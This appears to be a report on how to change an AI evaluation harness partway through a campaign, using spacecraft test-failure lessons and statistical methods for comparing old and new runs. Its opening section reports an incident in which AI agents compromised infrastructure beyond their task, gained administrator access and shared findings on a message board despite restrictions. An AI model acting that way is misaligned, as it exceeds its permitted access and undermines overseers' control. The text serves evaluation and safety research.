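The size of the batch matters because a single agent can start a board that hundreds of others then use. The formula above also applies to separate agents. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a board, the chance that at least one does is 2% with 200 agents and 86% with 20,000. If new restrictions cut each agent's chance to 1 in 100,000, the chance with 20,000 agents is still 18%, nine times as high as with 200 agents and no new restrictions. So if the June runs were much smaller, the restrictions could have made each agent less likely to start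 a board while the larger batch made a board more likely to appear.

OpenAI would have needed to keep a group of agents in the unchanged environment after 6 July to separate these effects, but it did not. It had good reason not to, since the old service had a flaw that gave agents administrator access. The record therefore shows that the restrictions failed to stop the behaviour, but not that they caused its new form.

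A safer experiment would use copies of the package service that are isolated from real systems. Only some copies would have the restrictions, and in each group some would keep the old messages while the rest would start empty. Researchers would run the same model on the same tasks in every copy and count the copies in which a board appeared. Counting agents would be misleading because agents that share a board influence each other, so 1,200 agents on one board are not independent results. To test carry-over through training, researchers could repeat the experiment with a version of the model saved before the first message in May, if one exists.

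Outside researchers cannot currently do this because OpenAI has shut down the internal model and locked away its weights. Wijk and colleagues could not run it even during their investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data.

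The outside investigation does not settle the question either. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their remit did not include checking its claims or examining how the behaviour arose in training. They had about 1,300 transcripts from after the restart, and could match 99 of 100 random messages from the board to an agent in that set. They had only one transcript from before the rebuild, so although they could describe July in detail, they could not compare it with June.

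They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, although agents running on that model had taken part in the incident. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### A hundredfold difference between harnesses

After the incident, OpenAI built a new evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with a production harness and system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) instead of the shorter, more generic prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

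This could be a much larger effect than any of the score differences between scaffolds, but OpenAI discloses little about the design. Its report attributes the effect to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. It does not give the model, the number of runs or the baseline rate. It says only that the rate "can" fall this far, which might describe the best of several results.

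The missing numbers matter because a hundredfold fall is hard to measure. Suppose agents compromised infrastructure in 100 of 500 runs with the research prompt and in 1 of 500 with the production harness, a hundredfold fall from 20% to 0.2%. With one case, the 95% confidence interval for the lower rate extends up to about 1.1%, so the true reduction could be as small as 18-fold. If the research-prompt rate were lower, OpenAI would need many more runs to support the same claim.

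OpenAI also does not separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the rest of the harness. The Codex system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, and that instruction alone might account for most of the fall. If so, evaluators who added a similar sentence halfway through a campaign might see a large improvement in behaviour without any change to the model's weights or tools.

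Even a true hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the incident. If 5% of 20,000 agents would compromise infrastructure under the research prompt, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number from 1,000 to ten. Ten agents working alone would do less damage than 1,000, but on a shared board any of them could pass its discoveries to the rest. A test that ran each agent separately would not detect this.

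OpenAI used the research harness to find out what the models could do with fewer safeguards, whereas the production harness is closer to what customers use. As with the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, each result describes a different system under test, so the lower rate doesn't make the research harness wrong.

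## Engineering rules for changing a test during qualification

Chemical plants, testing laboratories and spacecraft builders follow written rules when they change a procedure that is already in use. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to have a written procedure for changing their chemicals, technology, equipment or operating procedures (paragraph 1910.119(l), on management of change). The only exception is replacing a part with one that meets the same specification. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last and who must authorise it.

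Testing laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025:2017. Clause 7.2 lets a laboratory depart from its method only if the departure is documented, technically justified, authorised and accepted by the customer. If the laboratory changes a validated method (one shown to be fit for its purpose), it must find out what the change does, and validate the method again if the change affects the original validation.

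In spacecraft testing, the European standard ECSS-E-ST-10-03 calls for a readiness review before a test and a review board afterwards. NASA's rule on repeating tests is stricter than the laboratory rule. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) says engineers should rerun a test after correcting a fault in it, or after revising hardware or software, unless there is a clear reason not to. NASA drew this lesson from a spacecraft whose engineers repaired the wiring after a test but did not repeat the whole test.

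### The leg test on Mars Polar Lander

Lockheed Martin built Mars Polar Lander for NASA's JPL. The lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. As planned, it turned its antenna away from Earth to enter the atmosphere, but it was never heard from again. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives the probable cause as a false signal from the landing legs, which made the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

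Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could make a sensor signal touchdown for an average of 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and set a flag for that leg after two touchdown readings in a row.

About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checked for broken sensors by looking for any that still reported touchdown. The jolt was over by then, so every sensor passed. The software then began acting on the flags without having cleared them. A flag left over from the unfolding would stop the engines at once, and the lander would hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. Engineers on the next lander fixed this with one line of code that cleared the flag.

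The team had several chances to find the fault without a full test. According to JPL, a test of the leg on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signal. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensor, and they did not consider the false signal. Shortly before the landing, more than 50 JPL experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but they were satisfied with Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing.

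On 4 June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs on the spacecraft with the touchdown software running. This test could have exposed the fault, but a design error had left the sensors miswired. Thomas Young, who led a separate NASA review, told Spaceflight Now that the sensors therefore produced no signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

NASA wrote that nobody repeated the "full" leg deployment test, so someone may have run a smaller check. If a technician pressed on each foot after the repair and saw the touchdown signal appear, that would show that the wires were now connected correctly, but not what signals the sensors produce when the legs unfold.

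A repeat would probably have produced the false signal. If a false signal lasts d milliseconds and its timing relative to the software's readings is random, the chance that it covers two readings in a row is

P(d) = 0 for d ≤ 10,  (d − 10)/10 for 10 < d < 20,  and 1 for d ≥ 20.

After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of the similar 2001 lander at the low temperatures and pressures expected on Mars. The durations come from JPL, and the probabilities come from the formula.

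| Leg position | First test | Chance of setting the flag | Second test | Chance of setting the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 12 ms | 20% | 16 ms | 60% |
| 120° | 26.5 ms | 100% | 12 ms | 20% |
| 240° | 7.3 ms | 0% | 25 ms | 100% |

In both tests, one leg's signal lasted long enough to set the flag regardless of the timing. Spaceflight Now reported that the sensors tripped in four of five tests of the 2001 lander. In June 1998, someone would still have had to check the flags or continue the test to the simulated 40-metre point.

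Nobody can confirm that this fault destroyed the lander, because the lander sent no data during its descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other plausible causes, including rough ground and a loss of control. But the fault existed, and the 1998 test could not have detected it while the sensors were miswired.

### The wiring repair, step by step

Under the change procedure, an engineer first requests the wiring repair and records that it is needed because the sensors gave no signal when the legs unfolded. The record matters later because it shows what the original test could not detect.

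The next step is to assess what the change could do to the lander. Repairs can themselves cause damage. For example, while correcting a bolt hole in the lander's antenna mount, workers damaged one of the mount's two position sensors with static electricity. They replaced the damaged sensor and kept the other. JPL found no evidence of hidden damage to the sensor they kept, but noted that later testing of it was very limited.

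Engineers also have to assess how the change affects earlier results by listing every test whose result depended on the changed part. The leg test belongs on that list. It had shown no false touchdown signals, but with the wrong wiring it could not have shown any.

Someone then approves the change. After the loss, JPL's board recommended extra scrutiny for any departure from the principle "test as you fly, and fly as you test". It said the project should assess the departure, compensate for it (for example, with an independent check), record it in the risk plan and get senior management's agreement. In the case of the wiring, asking the sensor's engineer would also have helped, since the engineer probably knew about the false signals. Approval doesn't guarantee that a change is safe, since officials had reviewed the improvised procedure that damaged Apollo 13's oxygen tank.

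Pressing on each foot would be a sensible way to check the repaired wiring before a longer test. Engineers then record the procedure they ran, including any departures from the plan. With such a record, someone reading the results in 1999 could see that the sensors had not been working during the only full leg test with the touchdown software running.

The last step is to decide what to repeat. Checking the wires tests the repair, but only repeating the leg test replaces the result that the bad wiring made worthless. NASA's rule would have required repeating the leg test unless someone gave a clear reason to skip it, and having fixed the wiring would not have counted as one.

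JPL describes a much broader retest after another repair on the same spacecraft. The unit that fired the lander's explosive charges and operated its engine valves was one of three containing glass diodes that could crack. Engineers inspected all three, replaced ten cracked diodes, and put the units through vibration and two cycles of heating and cooling. They then reinstalled the units and tested every function of the lander. Later they removed the firing unit again to take out a component with faulty logic, then retested the unit and the whole lander. JPL thought the late work added some risk but judged the retest effective.

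### Changing the article or the test equipment

Engineers call the thing under test the article. If they change the article, they have to decide which earlier results still apply to the new version. If they change only the test equipment, the article is the same, but they need to check whether the earlier measurements were right. If the old equipment was faulty, they must also check whether it damaged the article, as a sticking vibration table damaged the HESSI spacecraft.

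The set that tested the firing unit, for example, responded only to electrical pulses above a certain strength. A channel could in theory pass the test and still fire a charge by accident with a somewhat weaker pulse, though JPL considered this implausible. Using a more sensitive test set would not change the spacecraft, but engineers would need to retest the channels to rule out a weak pulse.

The touchdown wiring was part of the lander, but the test also used it to detect a false signal. If the team had treated the repair only as a change to the lander, they might have thought it was enough to check the new wiring. NASA's rule avoids this problem because it covers faults in the test as well as changes to the hardware.

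A test's setup can also hide a fault. The lander was supposed to switch to a backup receiver if it received nothing from Earth for a set time. Because of a programming error, the countdown would not start until the lander had received a command after landing. If the main receiver failed during the descent, the lander could not receive that command, so the countdown would never start.

The engineers had run several tests that continued past the landing, but in each one they sent commands to the lander after the simulated touchdown to set up the receiver fault. Those commands started the countdown, so the tests could not reveal the error. JPL's investigators found it only after the loss, when they examined the code.

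Even with that error fixed, one setting would have prevented the switch. The countdown was set to 24 hours and restarted whenever the lander woke from sleep, but the lander never stayed awake that long. The team had not tested the software with the values it would use after landing. JPL therefore recommended retesting the logic whenever someone changes a setting it depends on. An agent's command limit is a setting of this kind.

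### The case against repeating everything

Repeating a test can wear out the test article. JPL's engineers had unfolded one set of test legs so many times that they suspected its false signals no longer matched those of the legs sent to Mars, which were unfolding for only the third time when the lander arrived. The investigators therefore used the 2001 lander, but most projects do not have a second spacecraft.

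Some tests destroy the hardware being tested. Mars Polar Lander carried two small probes, Deep Space 2, which were meant to hit the ground at about 200 metres per second. The project planned to crash a complete probe with its power on, then cancelled the test, partly to save time and partly to use the probe for a non-destructive test. Senior managers at JPL and NASA headquarters agreed.

NASA never received a signal from either probe. Nobody knows whether the crash test would have revealed why, but JPL's board recommended a full test of a powered probe before any similar mission. The project had followed a careful procedure, discussing the cancellation openly and obtaining approval at the highest level, but it still launched without knowing whether a working probe would survive the impact.

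Retesting also takes time and money. NASA had asked for the lander to be built for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, its previous Mars lander, and many of the staff worked 60 hours a week. When two battery cells short-circuited during vibration tests, there was no time to replace the whole batch. The team X-rayed the cells to find sound ones, and the battery it built from them passed its tests. When engineers know what the fault looks like, as they did here, a quicker check can be enough.

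A strict rule can also discourage repairs. If every correction requires a complete new campaign, people may leave a known fault in place, and later results will contain the same error. Leaving the touchdown sensors disconnected would have kept every leg test comparable with the first, but none of those tests would have checked the sensors. In an AI evaluation, a faulty grader would keep penalising correct answers until the campaign ended.

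Mars Polar Lander's managers limited changes to those that corrected known problems and resisted any that did not clearly help the mission. JPL's board thought this approach was generally sound. An evaluator who follows it would fix a broken grader halfway through a campaign but leave a clumsy prompt until the next one.

### The same steps in an AI evaluation

The same steps apply if evaluators have run half of the tasks, find that the agent's thirty-second command limit is cutting off test suites, and want to raise it to ten minutes.

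| Step | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|
| Request and reason | Record which runs lost a command to the limit |
| Effect on the system under test | Decide whether the result describes the weights alone or the agent with its limits |
| Effect on earlier results | Find every run in which a command reached thirty seconds, or all runs if the prompt states the limit |
| Approval | Ask someone who does not benefit from a higher score |
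| Trial | Run a few tasks that do not count |
| Record | Save the new version of the harness, the time of the change and which runs used it |
| Decision on repeats | Choose the runs to repeat before seeing new results |

The last step can inflate the score even if the new limit has no effect. Suppose an agent solves each task with a probability of 60%, and the evaluators repeat only the tasks it failed. On average it will solve 60% of those on the second attempt, which raises its score to 84%. Evaluators should therefore repeat the runs that the change could have affected, whether the agent passed or failed.

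Zhang and colleagues propose a Harness Card, a form that developers would publish with every benchmark score. It has seven parts: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Execution includes any command limit, context includes the rule for dropping old observations, and scheduling includes any automatic message telling the agent to continue. Governance covers permissions and the points at which a person has to approve an action.

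A Harness Card describes one configuration, so if the limit changes after the 250th task, evaluators need two cards and a list of the runs that used each. The card has no required fields for why someone changed a setting, who approved the change or which earlier results it affects. Evaluators would need to record these in a log like the ones engineers keep for a spacecraft. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that disclosure alone may not stop a developer from choosing the harness that favours its own model.

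Zhu and colleagues propose a shared harness specification with numbered versions. Each score would carry the number of the version that produced it, and nobody would directly compare scores from different versions. The specification's maintainers would discuss revisions in public and make them only in response to documented problems. Terminal-Bench's numbering is more flexible, since evaluators only need to rescore the saved results after a grader is corrected.

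The two groups disagree about whether everyone should use the same harness. Zhu and colleagues compare a shared harness to a wind tunnel, which holds the airflow constant so that engineers can compare wings. Zhang and colleagues object that any standard harness will suit some models better than others. They would also allow developers to use different harnesses, provided they disclose them.

Zhang and colleagues ran three models under three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench tasks, twice each, to show that the harness matters. The harnesses ranged from a minimal one to one with retries, self-checks and error recovery. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while the three models differed by 2.5 to 5 points under any one harness. But the researchers had chosen models with similar scores and designed the harnesses to differ, so this result was to be expected.

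They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Three of the six reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one run out of 200, so repeating the experiment could easily give a different number of reversals.

The experiment is more useful as an example of what a repeat costs. The final runs cost about $216 in total and would have taken 84 hours if run one after another. Running one model under one harness cost between $13 and $34. Larger evaluations cost far more, but an engineer would have trouble justifying not repeating a test of this size.

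Software also doesn't wear out under repeated testing the way hardware does, so evaluators who reset the environment can repeat a task as often as they like. They can also try a risky harness change on a copy and return to the earlier version if the change turns out badly.

Repeat runs are possible only while the model is available. METR could not run some older models on its revised tasks because their developers had withdrawn them, and OpenAI shut down the model behind most of the July attack. Evaluators who know a model is about to be withdrawn should do any repeat runs before then, even if the new harness is not quite finished.

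The services around the model may also have changed. Zhu and colleagues describe three web-search runs in which the agent received an outdated summary of a page, a website blocked its access, or the search index had changed without notice. In each case the grader marked the answer wrong, and the cause did not appear in the model's reasoning. They also note that a prompt can work through OpenAI's interface but fail through Microsoft's because the content filters differ. A repeat that uses another provider, or the same search tool six months later, is therefore a test with different equipment, even if the evaluators have not changed their own code.

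## How to check a revised AI evaluation

Suppose a small team is halfway through a campaign when it decides to raise an agent's command limit from thirty seconds to ten minutes. A bridge run can show what the change does. The team should write down its plan before it sees any new results:

1. Freeze the old harness and give it a version number.
2. Run it twice on the same tasks, to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed.
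3. Change one component at a time.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same tasks and models, in a random order that mixes the two.
5. Reset everything that an earlier run could have left behind.
6. Compare the scores task by task, then compare what the agents did.
7. Decide what to do with the old results, using a margin chosen in advance.

### Setting up the bridge run

Freezing the harness means keeping a copy that will still run in a year, including the environment images and the exact version of every package. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends storing the model version, provider, settings and an identifier for the exact state of the code with every log. The network's ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. Its guidance leaves most questions about agents to other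 documents, but says that many of the same practices apply to agents. It builds on draft voluntary practices that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for comment in January 2026 and described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

The network also warns against tuning a prompt or setting on the tasks used for the final result. If the team tries several time limits on the bridge tasks and keeps the one with the highest score, it will overestimate how much the new harness helps the agent. The team should choose the limit using other tasks.

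If the revision also changes how the scaffold drops old observations, the team needs an intermediate version with only the new time limit. Otherwise one change could raise the score while the other lowers it, and the team would see only their combined effect. Each intermediate version requires another run through the tasks.

For each task, the software should choose at random which harness goes first and run the two close together. If the company hosting the model fixes a bug during the campaign, the fix will then affect both harnesses about equally. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested how often models gave safe or "aligned" answers and found that the results for one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. A team that ran the old harness on one server and the new harness on another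 could mistake such a gap for an effect of the time limit.

Mixing old-harness and new-harness runs makes the two harnesses look more alike than they are if anything persists between runs, such as an agent's note that the test suite always times out. Every run therefore needs a fresh sandbox and an empty memory, and each harness needs its own copy of any shared service. To check for carryover, the team can compare new-harness runs that came straight after an old-harness run with those that came after another new-harness run.

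Running the old harness a second time shows how much scores can differ by chance. Kaplan ran the same questions twice on each of 40 model configurations. On a set of 180 questions, the two passes typically differed by about 3 percentage points, although nothing had changed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

These extra passes can be inexpensive. At the prices in Zhang and colleagues' harness experiment, running 200 tasks twice under each harness would cost roughly $50 to $140 per model.

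### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose the team runs one model once on each of 200 tasks under both limits, with these invented results:

| | Solved under the new harness | Failed under the new harness |
|---|---|---|
| Solved under the old harness | 102 | 18 |
| Failed under the old harness | 10 | 70 |

The score falls from 60% to 56%. To find out how precise that difference is, give each task a value of −1 if the agent solved it only under the old harness, +1 if only under the new one, and 0 if the outcome was the same. The average is

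(10 − 18) / 200 = −0.04,

a fall of 4 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the standard error from the variation in these task-level differences. The variance is the average squared difference minus the square of the average:

(18 + 10) / 200 − 0.04² = 0.1384.

The standard error is √(0.1384 / 200), or about 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −9.2 to +1.2 points.

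The interval includes zero, so the experiment does not show that the new harness lowers the score. If the harnesses were equally good, each of the 28 tasks with different outcomes would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would occur about 18% of the time. But the interval also includes a fall of nine points, which would matter in most campaigns.

The team could have predicted this problem. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, the effect size that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. Here that is 7.4 points. A team that wants to detect three-point changes needs a larger experiment.

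Without pairing, the team would have to treat the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks, which would raise the standard error to 4.9 points. To pair the results, the team has to save the task's identifier with each outcome. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of long reasoning, reports that the researchers kept the outcomes for each condition but did not link those for the same problem. As a result, they could not run a paired test on 5,000 problems and had to compare averages from three runs instead.

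### Showing that a change makes no practical difference

A test with few tasks will rarely find a difference between the harnesses even if there is one, so the team can't conclude that they are equivalent just because the difference is not statistically significant. To claim equivalence, the team needs an equivalence test, in which it sets a margin and checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than that.

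*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual method for showing equivalence, two one-sided tests. With a margin of 3 points, one test must rule out a fall of 3 points or more, and the other a rise of the same size. Both succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3 points. In the example, the interval runs from −8.3 to +0.3 points, so the result does not show equivalence within 3 points. The smallest margin it would satisfy is 8.3 points. Kaplan recommends reporting this figure so that readers can judge whether it is small enough for them.

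The margin should depend on the team's decision. A 3-point margin might suit a campaign comparing models ten points apart, but it would be too loose for models two points apart. A statistically significant change can still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models. None exceeded 4.8 points, so they passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin, but the largest would have failed with a 3-point margin.

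If outcomes continue to differ on the same share of tasks, the number of tasks needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus 3 points is

n = 0.1384 × (1.96 / 0.03)² ≈ 590.

Even 590 tasks may not be enough to establish equivalence. The 90% interval would be about plus or minus 2.5 points, so the observed difference would have to be smaller than about half a point. If the new limit had no average effect, that would happen only about 24% of the time, and the team would need about 1,330 tasks to raise the chance to 80%. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used a 2-point margin on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, but reported no equivalence test for a set of 77 because that set was too small.

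### Repeating the same tasks

Many agent benchmarks have fewer than 590 tasks, but the team can run each task several times. Repeated runs help if much of the disagreement comes from chance. Suppose the outcome changed on 20 of the 200 tasks in the second pass under the old harness. Most of the 28 disagreements between the old and new harnesses would then probably be ordinary variation.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that in paired comparisons, run-to-run variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Repeating runs can therefore make the results much more precise. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, scores from an unpaired comparison of single runs must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant. With pairing and repeated runs, a difference of 2 to 4 points can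 be enough.

With K runs per task under each harness, Miller's formula for the variance of the average difference is

SE² = [ω² + (σ²<sub>old</sub> + σ²<sub>new</sub>) / K] / n.

Here ω² measures how much the harness's real effect differs from task to task, and each σ² is the run-to-run variance under one harness. The two old passes disagreed on 20 of 200 tasks, so 2σ²<sub>old</sub> is about 0.10. If the new harness is equally variable, ω² is about 0.1384 − 0.10, or 0.038. This estimate is rough because the gap between 20 and 28 disagreements could be due to chance.

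The right interval also depends on what the team wants to conclude. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on the exact questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider set of questions they represent. If the team only wants to know whether the change affects its own 200 tasks, ω² drops out of the formula.

| Runs per task under each harness | 95% interval for similar tasks in general | 95% interval for these 200 tasks |
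|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| 2 | ±4.1 points | ±3.1 points |
| 5 | ±3.3 points | ±2.0 points |
| 10 | ±3.0 points | ±1.4 points |

Repeating the tests, however many times, would not narrow the interval for similar tasks in general below about 2.7 points either side, because the sample would still contain only 200 tasks.

Five attempts at each of 200 tasks give a less precise estimate than single attempts at 1,000 tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes. If the team treated all 1,000 attempts as independent, it would report an interval of ±2.3 points instead of ±3.3. The team can avoid this by averaging the attempts at each task and calculating the standard error from the 200 averages.

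Tasks can also form clusters, for example if several come from the same software project. Miller found that allowing for clusters nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, a set of 250 maths questions that each appear in ten languages, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, used an equivalence test to compare two sampling temperatures, but its pooled translation results treated versions of the same English text as independent, so their calculated uncertainty is probably too small. All agents that share a message board form one cluster.

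### When the change affects only some models

METR's move to a new harness lowered the scores of two models out of five by a statistically significant amount. This does not by itself show that the new harness affected those two differently from the other three. Suppose a new harness lowers model A's score by 6 points and model B's by 2, each with a standard error of 2.6. Only A's drop is significant, but the difference between the two drops is 4 points with a standard error of 3.7, so it could easily be chance.

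An interaction occurs when the effect of the harness depends on the model. To find one, the team has to test the difference between the effects, which it can do by calculating each model's change on each task and subtracting one model's change from the other's. Hardy and colleagues point out that an interaction, unlike a uniform shift, can change the models' ranking.

Kaplan's experiments include a very large interaction between a model's training data and whether it reasons before answering. He trained one version of Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice and another on advice that was 75% harmful. With reasoning on, the two versions' rates of aligned answers to questions about self-interest differed by 1.2 percentage points. With reasoning off, they differed by 30.4 points. Switching off reasoning therefore reduced the harmful-advice version's rate by about 29 points more than the other's.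 A team that had tested this setting only on the version trained on correct advice would have badly misjudged its effect on the other.

Testing more models also produces more false alarms. If the harness affects none of five models, the chance that at least one test is significant at the 5% level is about 23%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can correct for this with Holm's method. The smallest of the five p-values has to be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on, until one fails.

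### Comparing what the agents did

The team compares the scores first, then the transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends starting with a specific purpose. If the revision sets a new time limit, a good purpose is to find out how the agent checks its repairs.

Suppose the agent submitted its fix without running the full test suite in 90 of the 200 runs under the old harness and 40 of the 200 under the new one. On 60 tasks it skipped the suite only under the old harness, and on ten only under the new one. By the same calculation as before, the share of runs that skipped the suite fell by 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 18 to 32. The new limit clearly changed the agent's behaviour, although its effect on the score is uncertain.

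The team should choose a few such measures in advance and read a random sample of transcripts for anything it did not expect. It should then test anything it finds on fresh runs, since almost any two sets of transcripts will differ in some way. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) suggests asking the organisations that will use an agent which actions count as failures, because they know best which risks they can accept.

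Separate measures are more informative than one overall behaviour score. In a preliminary test of seven kinds of alignment, Kaplan found that harmful training clearly shifted two of them but left the combined score unchanged.

If people or a language model classify the transcripts, the team should mix those from the old and new versions and remove the version labels. Kaplan argues that a model's errors as a judge mostly cancel out if it makes the same ones before and after a change. But the judge may make different errors when the harness changes. For example, if the new version logs more of each command's output, the judge may detect more misconduct even though the agent behaves as before. The team can reduce this problem by giving the judge only the information that both versions record.

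### Rare behaviour

Score comparisons reveal very little about rare unsafe acts. On BrowseComp, Anthropic found unintended solutions in 0.24% of one set-up's runs and 0.87% of another's. To distinguish those rates with 80% power, the number of runs needed under each harness is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)² ≈ 2,200.

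With only 200 runs, the team would see no cases 62% of the time if the rate were 0.24%, and 17% of the time if it were 0.87%. If it saw none, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. Even if every case changed a result, the rise from 0.24% to 0.87% would move the score by only 0.63 points, so the harness could pass an equivalence test with a 3-point margin while this behaviour became more than three times as common.

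The team needs even more runs to show that a rare behaviour has not increased. If the true rate stays at 0.24%, the team needs about 10,700 runs under each harness for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling.

Most small teams don't have the resources for this, but they can use tasks that provoke the behaviour more often. If it occurs in 10% of runs on those tasks under the old harness and 25% under the new one, about 100 runs under each are enough to detect the difference. The result applies to tasks of that kind and doesn't give the rate in ordinary use. Teams can also count a more common step towards the unsafe act, such as an attempt to reach a blocked address. This helps only if the step and the act tend to rise and fall together.

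Detection errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. If an automated scanner wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, it will produce about 22 false alarms in 2,200 runs, compared with five real cases at the lower rate. Someone has to read every flagged transcript before the team compares the counts. They should also read a sample of the unflagged ones, because a scanner can miss real cases.

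### Re-marking, rerunning, linking or starting again

The team can now decide what to do with the results from the first half of the campaign.

| Decision | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|
| Keep the old results | The bridge run shows equivalence within the margin, and no important behaviour has changed |
| Mark the old runs again | Only the scoring changed, the saved files contain everything the new scorer needs, and the agents never saw their scores |
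| Rerun the old tasks | The change could affect what agents do, and the models are still available |
| Link the two series | Rerunning every model costs too much, and several models shift by similar amounts in the bridge run |
| Start a new series | Models respond very differently, the tasks now measure something else, or a bridge run is impossible |

The International Network suggests changing the first part of a version number for a significant redesign and the last for a bug fix. But a bug fix can change what an agent does, for example by extending a time limit, so this scheme does not always lead to the right decision about old runs. Terminal-Bench's scheme is more useful here because it bases the number on what should happen to those runs. The network also tells evaluators to assess whether a problem warrants rerunning the affected parts, but it gives no threshold.

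As with repeat runs, the team should mark passes again as well as failures. If a language model does the marking, the team must use the same version for both series. In Kaplan's experiment, a second marking of the same 600 replies gave the same label 98.5% of the time, so a few results will change even with an unchanged judge.

Repeating only the runs that hit the old time limit saves money, but it can bias the result. Suppose the agent runs the full test suite in half of its attempts, and the suite always exceeds the old limit of thirty seconds. Under the new limit, the agent solves 80% of tasks when it runs the suite and 40% when it doesn't, so its true success rate is 60%. If the team keeps the attempts without the suite and restarts the others, half of the restarted attempts will skip the suite, and the combined score will be 50%. The team can avoid this by resuming each affected run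 from a snapshot taken just before the slow command. If it has no snapshots, it should rerun all the tasks.

Linking means estimating how far the new harness shifts scores and adjusting the old ones to match. Suppose five models' scores fall by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points under the new harness. The average fall is 4 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 points either side. A sixth model, tested only under the old harness, may respond differently from the average, so the conversion alone gives its score an uncertainty of about 4.8 points either side. A linked series can therefore show a broad trend but be too imprecise to rank similar models.

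A fixed adjustment in points also works badly near the top or bottom of the scale. If the new harness lowers the odds of success enough to take a score from 50% to 46%, the same proportional change in odds takes 95% only to about 94%. NIST demonstrates a statistical model called a generalised linear mixed model, which can work with odds and estimate each question's difficulty. Hardy and colleagues fitted one with separate terms for tasks, models, scaffolds and their combinations. A team could do the same with old and new harnesses, but with only a few models it would learn little about how much the harness effect varies between models.

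### When an old model is no longer available

The team can still re-score a withdrawn model's saved runs. If the revision could have changed the model's behaviour, the team can leave its score in the old series, or use other models to convert it to the new series and label it as an estimate. In a chart, a visible break between the two series is better than a continuous line that hides the change, as NAEP's unexplained 1986 reading scores showed.

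If the team knows in advance that a model will be withdrawn, its last runs of that model should use the new harness as well as any new tasks. METR ran o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on its new tasks only under the old harness, so it did not measure how the new harness would have affected those models.

The team can also include an open-weight model in every campaign and keep a copy of its weights and the software that runs it, so that it can repeat the old tests years later. One reference model is not enough to adjust the scores of all the others, because a harness change may affect it differently. Several models from different developers, with a range of abilities, would give a better estimate of how much the change shifts scores and show how much that shift varies between models.
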